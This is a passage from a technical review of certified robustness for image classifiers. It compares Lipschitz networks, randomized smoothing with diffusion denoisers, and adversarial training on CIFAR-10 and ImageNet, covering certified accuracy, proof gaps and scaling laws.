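A BRONet trained with two million generated images certifies about as many photographs at 36/255 (40.7 per cent) as a LipNeXt with almost twelve times as many parameters and no generated images (40.3 per cent). The generated images added 3.1 percentage points to BRONet's certified accuracy, more than three times what LipNeXt gained by going from one to two billion parameters. LipNeXt still classifies more unaltered images correctly. Hu and colleagues did not train LipNeXt on generated ImageNet images, so it is unclear how much a model would gain from both generated images and more parameters.

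The CIFAR-10 results separate the effects of network size and training data more clearly because Hu and colleagues varied both. They attribute the drop at 108/255 between the networks with 64 million and 256 million parameters to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones. The table shows the results after they added generated images.

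| LipNeXt on CIFAR-10 | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 million, no generated images | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| 256 million, no generated images | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| 256 million, generated images | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| 512 million, generated images | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Training with generated images raised the certified accuracy of the LipNeXt with 256 million parameters by 6.0 percentage points at radius 36/255 and 11.6 at 108/255. With these images, doubling the parameters added only another 2.5 and 0.9 points, but it no longer reduced certified accuracy at any radius. A BRONet with 68 million parameters, also trained with generated images, reaches 78.3 and 54.5 per cent at the same two radii. This is less than one point below the smaller LipNeXt, which is almost four times its size.

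On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, however, going from 64 to 256 million parameters without generated images raised certified accuracy at all three radii, including by 2.8 points on TinyImageNet at 108/255. These datasets have more classes, so a small network may lack the capacity to separate the classes even on the training images.

### The law of robustness

A theorem by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke gives a theoretical reason to expect that robustness requires large networks. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), they consider a model with p parameters that fits n training examples with d input values each. The labels contain some random noise, and the model fits them so closely that it reproduces part of the noise. Under their assumptions, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

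√(nd/p),

ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Roughly n parameters can be enough to fit n labels, but keeping the constant small while doing so takes about n × d.

The proof's main assumption, isoperimetry, is that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant over most of the data, as is true for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a probability of only roughly exp(−nd/L²) of matching the noise in n labels. A model with p parameters of limited size can represent only about exp(p) noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which gives the bound above.

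CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so n × d is about 154 million. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and at 224 by 224 pixels n × d is about 193 billion, almost a hundred times the parameter count of the largest LipNeXt. These figures are rough because the theorem leaves out constants and assumes a particular scaling of the inputs. Photographs also vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixel values, which would reduce the effective d.

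The law gives a necessary condition for fitting noisy training data smoothly. It does not guarantee that a network with n × d parameters will be smooth, that gradient descent will find suitable weights, or that the network will be robust on new images. The LipNeXt with 256 million parameters exceeds n × d for CIFAR-10, yet it certified fewer test images at 108/255 than the smaller version. The law also allows a smaller network to have a constant of 1. Such a network cannot fit all the noisy labels closely, but a close fit may be unnecessary.

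### How certified accuracy grows with data

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, measured how the amount of training data affects certified accuracy. They trained Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, making more passes through the smaller subsets so that every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains levelled off.

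Certified accuracy cannot keep growing at this rate, since it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Prach and Lampert found that it follows an S-shaped curve, which is flat when there is very little data, rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of images, and flattens again near the top. They suggest a reason for the logarithmic rise. If the answer at a test image depends mainly on a few nearby training images, the chance that the nth training image becomes one of them is proportional to 1/n, and the sum of these chances grows like ln n.

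To check whether the networks were too small, Prach and Lampert removed data augmentation and trained for 3,000 passes over the data. A fully connected Lipschitz network then reached almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. It therefore had enough capacity to fit the 50,000 training images robustly but failed to generalise. The constraints on the architecture did not prevent ordinary generalisation either. By changing only the loss function, they trained one Lipschitz design to 93.2 per cent clean accuracy with no certified accuracy, or to 76.8 per cent clean accuracy with 61.7 per cent certified accuracy.

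They also prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their example, each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. One last coordinate, of tiny size δ, reveals the label through its sign. An ordinary classifier can be right every time by reading this coordinate. But an attacker can set it to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule combination by combination. For 50,000 training examples, the proof uses 23 coordinates, which gives about 4.2 million combinations. The training set contains at most 1.2 per cent of them, and on average any learning method has a robust accuracy below 51 per cent, even though a perfectly robust classifier exists.

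CIFAR-10 has a milder form of this property. Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of images varies most, and discarded the 512 strongest directions. The rest contain only about 2 per cent of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on them classified 85 per cent of test images correctly. A Lipschitz network certified only 9 per cent, no better than guessing, because a small perturbation can overwrite these faint patterns. The 16 strongest directions contain 72 per cent of the variation, but even an ordinary network limited to them classified only 43 per cent of test images correctly. Robust classifiers have to rely on strong patterns, and on CIFAR-10 the strongest ones generalise poorly.

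Generated images can partly make up for the shortage of real ones. Brau and colleagues, citing 2024 work by Altstidl and co-workers on generated data for certified training, report that certified accuracy rises steadily with the number of generated images, by up to eight points. These images also bring in information from outside the original dataset. Prach and Lampert note that one widely used set was filtered with a model trained on 940 million other images.

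In experiments with up to one million generated images, Prach and Lampert found that the gains from adding images eventually faded for Lipschitz networks of a fixed size. They think lower image quality may be part of the reason, and expect larger networks to become useful once there is far more data. More data alone would not make the simplest robust method practical. That method gives each image the label of its nearest training example, and they estimate from the distances between CIFAR-10 images that it would take at least 10³¹ images to bring the nearest example within an l2 distance of about 1.

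## Randomized smoothing on ImageNet

Unlike the Lipschitz designs, randomized smoothing does not constrain the network's layers, so it can use large pretrained models. On ImageNet, it has certified far more images against l2 perturbations than Lipschitz networks have.

### From votes to a radius

For a base classifier f, Cohen and colleagues define a smoothed classifier g. At an image x, g returns the class that f is most likely to return for x + η, where η is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every colour value. For a neural network, nobody can compute this probability exactly, so the program estimates it from samples:

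1. It runs f on 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common class, A, as its guess.
2. It runs f on n fresh copies, usually 10,000 or 100,000, and counts the votes for A.
3. From the count it computes a lower bound p on the true probability of A. The chance that p is too high is at most α, usually 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, it returns A with the certified radius r = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise it abstains.

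Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, if σ is 0.5 and the network classifies 90,000 of 100,000 copies as A, then p is about 0.897 and the radius is about 0.63. For a radius of 1 at the same noise level, p must reach 0.977. More noise gives a larger radius for the same p, but it also hides more of the image, so p tends to fall.

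The certificate applies to g, but the program can only estimate g's answer. When the program predicts without certifying, it abstains if the vote is too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12 per cent of images when it used 100 copies of each, and on 1 per cent when it used 10,000. They also point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change g's answer, but may make the vote so close that the program often abstains.

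### Why the network's size does not enter the proof

The proof covers every base classifier f that could have produced the same vote. Suppose f returns A with probability at least p on noisy copies of x, and an attacker shifts x by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with the image, while the region where f returns A stays in place. The proof must find the smallest share of the shifted cloud that this region can contain.

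By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, the worst region consists of the points whose density under the original cloud is highest relative to their density under the shifted one. For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary, perpendicular to δ and at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the centre of the cloud is closer to the boundary by ‖δ‖₂, and the share of votes for A is

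Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

The argument doesn't use f's layers, weights or activations, so f doesn't have to be a neural network. A larger network changes only the votes and the time per run. The radius is the largest anyone can prove from this vote alone, because a classifier with that flat boundary would change its answer just beyond that radius.

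If h(x) is the probability that f returns A on noisy copies of x, then the smoothed score Φ⁻¹(h(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however erratic f is. The score is zero when A has half the votes. At the original image it is at least r/σ, so A keeps its majority within a distance of r. Averaging over noise limits the Lipschitz constant, and the designer sets the limit by choosing σ, whereas a Lipschitz network limits its constant through its weights.

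### The ceiling set by sampling

Even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that the probability of A is 1. If all n copies vote for A, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a class with a smaller probability would win every vote with a chance of less than α. The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

The table gives this ceiling for σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001. The last column converts it to l-infinity on a 224 by 224 image by dividing by √d, which is about 388.

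| Copies, all agreeing | Lower bound on the probability | Largest l2 radius | Largest l-infinity radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 | 0.49/255 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 | 0.81/255 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 | 1.05/255 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 | 1.25/255 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99931% | 2.17 | 1.43/255 |

Each tenfold increase in computation raises the maximum certifiable radius by less than the one before. At this noise level, certifying the l2 radius of about 12.2 that covers l-infinity 8/255 would require roughly 10¹³¹ noisy copies, all classified the same way. Raising σ increases the maximum radius in proportion, but only if the base classifier still recognises the image. Reducing α, the allowed chance of error, from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the maximum radius for 100,000 copies only from 1.91 to 1.82.

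### Better base classifiers

An ordinary network does badly as a base classifier because it wasn't trained on images like the noisy copies. With σ = 0.5, the noise on a 224 by 224 image has an l2 length of about 194, a hundred times the largest radius in the table for 100,000 copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained a ResNet-50, which has about 26 million parameters, on noisy images. They certified 49 per cent of 500 ImageNet test images at a radius of 0.5 and 37 per cent at a radius of 1. By early 2022, better training methods had raised the best published figures to 57.0 and 44.6 per cent.

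The largest improvement came from removing the noise before classification. Salman and co-workers proposed this method, called denoised smoothing, in 2020 and trained denoisers for it. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues instead used a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise from pictures. Both the diffusion model and the classifier were off-the-shelf models.

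A diffusion model trains on mixtures √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise, for many values of a. To match smoothing noise of standard deviation σ, the program chooses a so that (1 − a)/a = σ², and multiplies the noisy copy by √a. The model's pixel scale runs from −1 to 1, which doubles σ, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale corresponds to a = ½. The model then estimates the clean image in one step, and the classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because the denoiser and classifier together serve as f.

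The table compares certified accuracies on ImageNet, in per cent. All the diffusion rows use the same 552-million-parameter denoiser. The last three come from *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025).

| Base classifier | Classifier parameters | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 26 million | 500 | 49 | 37 |
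| Denoiser and BEiT-large (Carlini and colleagues) | 305 million | 1,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 |
| Denoiser and BEiT-v2 (Hedayatnia and colleagues) | 87 million | 100 | 62 | 54 |
| The same, fine-tuned on denoised images | 87 million | 100 | 68 | 59 |
| The same, fine-tuned on the hardest noise | 87 million | 100 | 74 | 64 |

Hedayatnia and colleagues note that a denoised image differs from the original by an amount proportional to the denoiser's error in estimating the noise. These differences take the classifier outside its training data. Their method adjusts the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the denoised result. With only 100 test images, each score has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way. The improvement from 59 to 64 per cent at radius 1 is a net gain of five images, which is weak evidence that the method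 outperforms ordinary fine-tuning.

The scores at the two radii also come from different noise levels. With σ = 0.25 and 10,000 noisy copies of each image, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.80. The classifier that certified 71.1 per cent of Carlini and colleagues' images at radius 0.5 therefore certified none at radius 1. With σ = 0.5, the figures were 67.8 per cent at radius 0.5 and 54.3 per cent at radius 1.

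*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) aims to avoid this tradeoff by choosing σ separately for each image. A second network predicts the best noise level, and smoothing certifies that this choice stays constant near the image. The final radius is the smaller of the radii certified for σ and for the classification, and the two chances of error add up. On ImageNet, the method certified 60.6 per cent of images at radius 0.5 and 48.0 per cent at radius 1, against 55.8 and 41.0 per cent for an earlier adaptive method. But Sun and colleagues certified more images, 64.4 and 52.4 per cent, when they ran Carlini and colleagues' networks with σ fixed at 0.5. The adaptive method did better than these networks only at radius 2, where it certified 17.0 per cent and they certified none, but a fixed σ of 1 certified 24.0 per cent at that radius.

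### Classifier size, pretraining and denoiser

The jump from 37 to 54.3 per cent at radius 1 came after Carlini and colleagues used a larger classifier, pretrained it on additional images, and put a diffusion model in front of it. They separated some of these effects by comparing two classifiers behind the same 50-million-parameter denoiser on the full CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives certified accuracy in per cent.

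| Classifier | Parameters | Extra training images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | 36 million | no | 55.7 | 26.1 |
| Wide ResNet, fine-tuned | 36 million | no | 63.8 | 36.4 |
| Vision transformer | 87 million | yes | 63.0 | 32.1 |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | 87 million | yes | 65.5 | 35.5 |

Without fine-tuning, the larger pretrained classifier's certified accuracy was six to seven points higher. Fine-tuning both classifiers on denoised images removed most of this advantage, and at radius 1 the smaller one had slightly higher certified accuracy. Much of the benefit of size and pretraining therefore seems to have come from tolerating the denoiser's errors, which a small network can learn to do. The comparison can't separate the effects of size and pretraining, because the two classifiers differ in both, and in architecture.

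The ImageNet results don't show a clear effect of classifier size either. With the same denoiser and no fine-tuning, a classifier with 87 million parameters had a certified accuracy of 54 per cent at radius 1, and one with 305 million had 54.3 per cent. However, the two classifiers had different pretraining and test images, and the smaller one's score comes from 100 images.

The evidence on the denoiser is clearer. Training on many noise levels gave better results even at a single level. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models for CIFAR-10 on different ranges of noise and used each to denoise images for the same vision transformer. At σ = 0.5, the classifier labelled 60.1 per cent of denoised images correctly with a denoiser trained only on that noise level. This rose to 68.1 per cent with three noise levels and to 72.3 per cent with the full range used for image generation.

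Running the denoiser repeatedly, as in image generation, can reduce accuracy. Each standard step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in plausible details that may belong to another class. A sampler that adds no noise between steps raised the Wide ResNet's accuracy at σ = 1 from 35.8 to 53.8 per cent, but it ran the diffusion model 35 times for every noisy copy.

In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) guide each denoising step back towards the original image and account for this extra use of the image in the proof. They tested 250 ImageNet images and counted those with a correct certificate of any positive radius. At σ = 1, one-step denoising was still best, with 62.0 per cent against 60.4 per cent for the guided method with five votes per copy. At σ = 2, the guided method did better, with 32.0 per cent against 26.8 per cent for one-step denoising.

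### Limits set by the dimension of the input

The sampling ceiling is one obstacle to l-infinity certificates. Three groups have proved further limits that depend on d, the number of input values, but not on the number of parameters in the network, so they are the same for a larger or smaller base classifier.

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, study noise drawn independently for each of the d input values from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that for any lp norm with p above 2, the certifiable radius falls at least as fast as 1/d^(1/2 − 1/p), which is 1/√d for l-infinity. Their proof uses a classifier that depends only on the sum of the input values. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because the independent noise values partly cancel. An attacker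 who adds ε to every value moves the sum by εd, so an ε of around σ/√d is enough to change the answer.

Other noise shapes can therefore improve on Gaussian noise by at most a constant factor when the share of votes is fixed. With two classes, σ = 0.5 and 99 per cent of the votes for A, the theorem limits the certified radius for any such noise to 2.3/255 on a 224 by 224 image, while Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255. Noise spread uniformly over a cube does worse in high dimensions, and its limit falls as 1/d. On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues found that the shape of the noise hardly affected the base classifier's accuracy at a fixed σ.

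Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence and allow any noise distribution. They require the guarantee to hold for every possible base classifier whenever the top class leads the runner-up by more than a given gap. The noise distribution must then change little when an attacker shifts it, so for l-infinity attacks the noise variance in at least 99 per cent of the input values must grow in proportion to d. They conclude that dividing an l2 radius by √d gives almost the largest l-infinity radius that smoothing can certify.

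The theorem gives a rate of growth for the required noise, but its constants are loose. For an l-infinity radius of 8/255, a 224 by 224 image and a gap of 50 percentage points, its lower bound on the average noise level is about 0.6, whereas Gaussian smoothing needs about 18.

*Completing the Picture* (Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues, 2021) extended the negative results to l2 for continuous noise distributions that are symmetric about the origin. Its upper bounds on the radius contain a factor of 1/√d, although the formula σΦ⁻¹(p) does not depend on d. These are compatible because the total length of Gaussian noise with a fixed σ per value grows as √d, which cancels the factor.

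### Replies to the dimension limits

Higher resolution adds redundancy as well as dimensions, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 7 by 7 block turns a 224 by 224 image into a 32 by 32 one and divides the noise level σ by seven. With 100,000 noisy copies, an l-infinity certificate of 8/255 requires a σ of at least 3.2 on the large image, which averaging reduces to 0.46, the same level a CIFAR-10 image needs for that radius. If a class remains recognisable at the lower resolution, extra pixels need not make the l-infinity problem harder than it is on CIFAR-10, where smoothing already does poorly at 8/255.

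*Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) questions the assumption that a certificate can use only one share of votes. Such a certificate has to allow for the worst case, a flat boundary, even if the real boundary curves around the image.

For example, suppose the base classifier returns A inside a ball centred on x and B outside it, and 90 per cent of noisy copies fall inside. The standard certificate is 1.28σ, but at ImageNet's dimension the smoothed classifier's true l2 radius is about 26σ. This is because a random noise vector is almost perpendicular to the attacker's shift, so the shift barely lengthens it. A second noise level can distinguish the ball from a flat boundary with the same 90 per cent vote. If σ falls by 1 per cent, the share of votes for A rises to almost 100 per cent for the ball but only to 90.2 per cent for the flat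 boundary.

Ettedgui and colleagues prove that a program that probes the base classifier with several noise distributions could come as close as desired to the best possible certificate. The earlier theorems still hold, because the extra information rules out many of the classifiers those theorems cover. The extra probing doesn't change the smoothed classifier or its accuracy. But the result is theoretical, and each additional distribution requires more runs of the base classifier.

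Dual smoothing, proposed by Xia, Yu and colleagues in 2024, reduces the dimension instead. It splits an image with d values into two smaller images with m and n values, where m + n = d, smooths each separately and combines the results. The upper bound on the l2 radius falls as 1/√m + 1/√n instead of 1/√d. For two equal halves, this sum is 2.8/√d, so the bound improves by a useful constant factor but still declines at the same rate as d grows. Sun and colleagues' method has a similar name but addresses the choice of noise level, not the dimension.

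### Deterministic certificates at radius 1

At an l2 radius of 1, Cohen and colleagues' 2019 ResNet-50 certified 37 per cent of ImageNet images, while the largest LipNeXt certifies 22.4 per cent. The ResNet-50 had about one eightieth as many parameters and used no extra training images. Carlini and colleagues reached 54.3 per cent at the same radius, but that comparison is less equal because their classifier had additional training data. The gap is also large at 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2 per cent. Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1 per cent at 0.5, and those certificates also cover 36/255 because it is a smaller radius.

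LipNeXt needs only one run per image, whereas Carlini and colleagues used 10,000. Their diffusion model and classifier reportedly take 1.5 seconds per image on an A100 graphics card, in batches of 32. One certificate therefore takes about eight minutes if 1.5 seconds is the time for a whole batch, or more than four hours if it is the time for each noisy copy.

A program can use fewer copies if it needs to certify only one radius, but the sampling ceiling sets a minimum. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 1 takes at least 301 copies, even if they all agree. At σ = 1, 40 are enough if they all agree, but Carlini and colleagues' certified accuracy at radius 1 with this much noise was 42.0 per cent, even with 10,000 copies.

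*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times as fast and higher certified accuracy. The method passes the noise through a locally linearized version of the network to approximate the distribution of its outputs. The linearized network can differ from the real one, so a radius computed this way is valid for the deployed classifier only if the proof also bounds the approximation error. Counting the real network's votes avoids this problem but requires many more runs.

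## Certified and attacked accuracy on the same data

On CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the highest certified accuracy that Melis and colleagues list is SortNet's 40.4 per cent. Adversarially trained networks score much higher under attack, but nobody has proved that their scores would hold against every attack within that radius. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that classified 73.7 per cent of the test images correctly under AutoAttack, about three points above the previous record. The gap between the certified and attacked figures is therefore 33 points, and any higher score under attack since then would widen it.

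The gap has two possible causes. A verifier may fail to certify images at which the network really is robust, or the training that makes a network certifiable may also make it less accurate and less robust. Running AutoAttack on a certified network separates the two:

- The proof gap is the network's AutoAttack accuracy minus its certified accuracy. A perfect verifier could not add more than this.
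- The training gap is the AutoAttack accuracy of an adversarially trained network minus that of the certified one.

### The split in l-infinity

Melis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their AD-CERT networks and on the adversarially trained teacher networks. Teacher and student have the same small architecture, CNN7, so the difference between them comes from training. The table gives accuracies in per cent and gaps in percentage points.

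| Dataset and radius | Teacher, attacked | AD-CERT, attacked | AD-CERT, certified | Training gap | Proof gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 | −0.81 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 4.02 | 3.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 5.30 | 0.85 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.02 | 2.95 |

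At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a perfect verifier could raise AD-CERT's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 points. The possible gain is similarly small for older methods. In figures that Lai and colleagues collected from the literature, a network trained with IBP had 35.4 per cent accuracy under attack and 35.3 per cent certified accuracy.

The training gap is far larger. It is 37.0 points at 8/255 when measured against Bartoldson and colleagues' network. Only 5.3 of those points separate AD-CERT from its own teacher. The other 31.7 separate the teacher from that network, which has 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million samples, most of them generated. These 31.7 points are due to certification only if certified training cannot benefit from a similarly large network and dataset. For network size, the evidence suggests it cannot, since doubling the width of a CNN7 changed certified accuracy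 at 8/255 by less than one point.

Most of the accuracy gap between the two training methods exists before any attack. AD-CERT classifies 53.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly, against 93.7 per cent for Bartoldson and colleagues' adversarially trained network. AutoAttack lowers AD-CERT's accuracy by 17 points and the other network's by 20. The adversarially trained network is therefore more accurate under attack than AD-CERT is on unaltered images.

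At 2/255 the two gaps are closer. The proof gap is 3.3 points, and the training gap between AD-CERT and its teacher is 4.0. Bartoldson and colleagues did not train for this radius, but every perturbation of up to 2/255 is also within 8/255, so their network should keep at least 73.7 per cent accuracy. Measured against their network, the training gap would be at least 5.3 points. The constraints of certified training therefore account for more of the lost accuracy than loose proofs do at both radii, although a better verifier could make a noticeable difference at 2/255. On TinyImageNet the proof gap is larger than the gap between teacher and student.

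MNIST at radius 0.3 is an exception. AD-CERT's certified accuracy is slightly higher than the teacher's accuracy under attack, so the certified network is provably more robust than the teacher on these test images.

### Exchanging one gap for the other

The size of each gap depends on how strongly training favours provability. AD-CERT's main loss is

(1 − α) × KL(teacher on x ‖ student on attacked x) + α × interval loss,

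where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of class probabilities is from another. The student learns to give the attacked image the probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered one. This sets a finite target for the margin. If the teacher assigns 0.8 to one class and 0.1 to another, the student's scores for them should differ by ln 8, or about 2.1, whereas ordinary adversarial training always rewards a wider margin.

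Melis and colleagues varied α, the weight on the interval term, between 0.05 and 0.0005 on TinyImageNet. As α fell, accuracy on both unaltered and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy rose at first, then dropped steeply. Lowering α narrows the training gap, but past some point it widens the proof gap by more. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a student trained without the interval term had 73.6 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack, about five points more than AD-CERT.

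Attacked and certified accuracy can rank networks differently. When Melis and colleagues retrained the competing method CC-DIST at 2/255 with their own teacher and settings, its accuracy under attack was 70.0 per cent, compared with 68.4 for AD-CERT, but its certified accuracy was only 59.8 per cent, compared with 65.2. CC-DIST had reached a certified accuracy of 64.6 per cent with its original teacher and tuning, so the contrast depends partly on the settings.

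The teachers are the extreme case. Melis and colleagues gave the verifier α,β-CROWN 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images, and it proved none of them robust for any teacher, so they put the teachers' certified accuracy at roughly zero. Ten images are weak evidence, because a network with a certified accuracy of 25 per cent would yield no proofs in ten about one time in twenty. But if the estimate is right, almost all of the teacher's 42 per cent attacked accuracy at 8/255 is proof gap. Loose proofs are then also the underlying reason for the training gap, because developers restrict certified networks so that verifiers can handle them.

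Nobody knows how robust the adversarially trained networks are. They may be stable at nearly every image where AutoAttack failed, though proving this would take too much computation, or a better attack may succeed on many of those images. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a simpler attack, with 40 gradient steps, typically leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. An attack stronger than AutoAttack could lower their network's 73.7 per cent by an unknown amount, but it could lower AD-CERT's 36.7 per cent by at most 0.85 points, because the rest is certified.

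### Looser certificates in l2

Lipschitz networks have much larger proof gaps. Lai and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a BRONet with 37 million parameters, trained without generated images. Without an attack, this design classified 81.1 per cent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, 54.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 41.0 per cent on TinyImageNet. The table shows the remaining accuracy at each l2 radius, in per cent, and the proof gap in percentage points.

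| Dataset and radius | BRONet, attacked | BRONet, certified | Proof gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 76.1 | 69.9 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 72/255 | 69.7 | 55.3 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 108/255 | 62.6 | 40.4 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 36/255 | 47.3 | 40.0 | 7.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 72/255 | 41.0 | 28.7 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR-100, 108/255 | 35.5 | 19.4 | 16.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 36/255 | 36.3 | 29.2 | 7.1 |
| TinyImageNet, 72/255 | 31.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |
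| TinyImageNet, 108/255 | 27.5 | 12.3 | 15.2 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between attacked and certified accuracy grows from 6.2 percentage points at a radius of 36/255 to 22.2 at 108/255. Accuracy under attack at a given radius is close to certified accuracy at half that radius. For example, attacked accuracy at 72/255 is 69.7 per cent, and certified accuracy at 36/255 is 69.9 per cent. On the other two datasets, the attack radius is slightly more than twice the certified radius at the same accuracy. This difference is expected because the certificate has to allow for the scores changing at the maximum rate all the way to the decision boundary. Some of it may also come from attacks that failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

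Lai and colleagues did not attack an adversarially trained network in l2, so the size of the training gap there is unknown. At 36/255, it would exceed the proof gap only if such a network kept more than 82.3 per cent accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. That seems attainable, because adversarially trained networks can classify over 93 per cent of unaltered images correctly. At 108/255 the threshold is 84.8 per cent, so loose proofs account for a much larger share of any loss there than for AD-CERT at 8/255.

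Lai and colleagues also ran l-infinity attacks on a larger BRONet, with 68 million parameters. At a radius of 2/255, its accuracy under attack was 68.8 per cent, almost the same as AD-CERT's. Its certified accuracy is much lower. The certificates are in l2, and an l2 ball needs a radius of about 111/255 to contain the l-infinity ball of radius 2/255. The network's certified accuracy is already down to 42.5 per cent at an l2 radius of 108/255, so the gap between attacked and certified accuracy is at least 26 points, compared with 3.3 for AD-CERT. At an l-infinity radius of 8/255, the network's accuracy under attack was only 21.0 per cent.

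### A scaling law for adversarial training

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computation would close the distance between 74 and 100 per cent. They trained convolutional networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, nearly all of which each network saw only once. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which is zero when generated images have the same statistics as real ones. For perfect images, N parameters and D training images, their fitted law is

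loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48.

For lower-quality images, the constant 0.48 is multiplied by (1 + FID)^0.16 and the 9.89 by (1 + FID)^−0.28. Lower image quality therefore raises the loss that scaling cannot remove and reduces the amount that adding images can remove.

The loss combines errors on unaltered and attacked images. A straight line fitted to the trained networks converts it to accuracy under attack:

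accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss.

With unlimited parameters and perfect images, only the constant of 0.48 remains, which gives a plateau of about 90 per cent. With the study's best generator, which had an FID of 1.65, the constant rises to 0.56 and the plateau falls to about 84 per cent.

These plateaus are extrapolated far beyond the measured results, since the best network in the study reached only 73.7 per cent. A second formula, which fitted the low-quality data better, has a constant of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which puts the limit for perfect images at about 87 per cent. The evidence that a limit exists well below 100 per cent is stronger than the evidence for its exact value.

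Training takes about 7,822 × N × D arithmetic operations, compared with the usual estimate of 6 × N × D for language models. The factor is larger partly because each training step includes a ten-step attack, which makes the step take nine times as many operations, and partly because a convolution applies each weight at many positions. By this formula, training the record network took about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance, which they put at about 90 per cent, would take 10³⁰ operations. That is about 700 million times as many, and would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics cards of the time.

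They also used the law to make better use of a fixed amount of computation. According to the law, when the images are good, network size and the number of images should increase at about the same rate. The previous record of 70.7 per cent came from a network with 267 million parameters, which by the law was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, reached 71.6 per cent.

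### How each score responds to size and data

At the size of the record network, the law predicts that doubling the parameters would add about 0.7 points of attacked accuracy and doubling the images about 0.8. Extra images help more when the dataset is smaller. The predicted gain from going from 5 million to 100 million images is about eight points, or nearly two per doubling.

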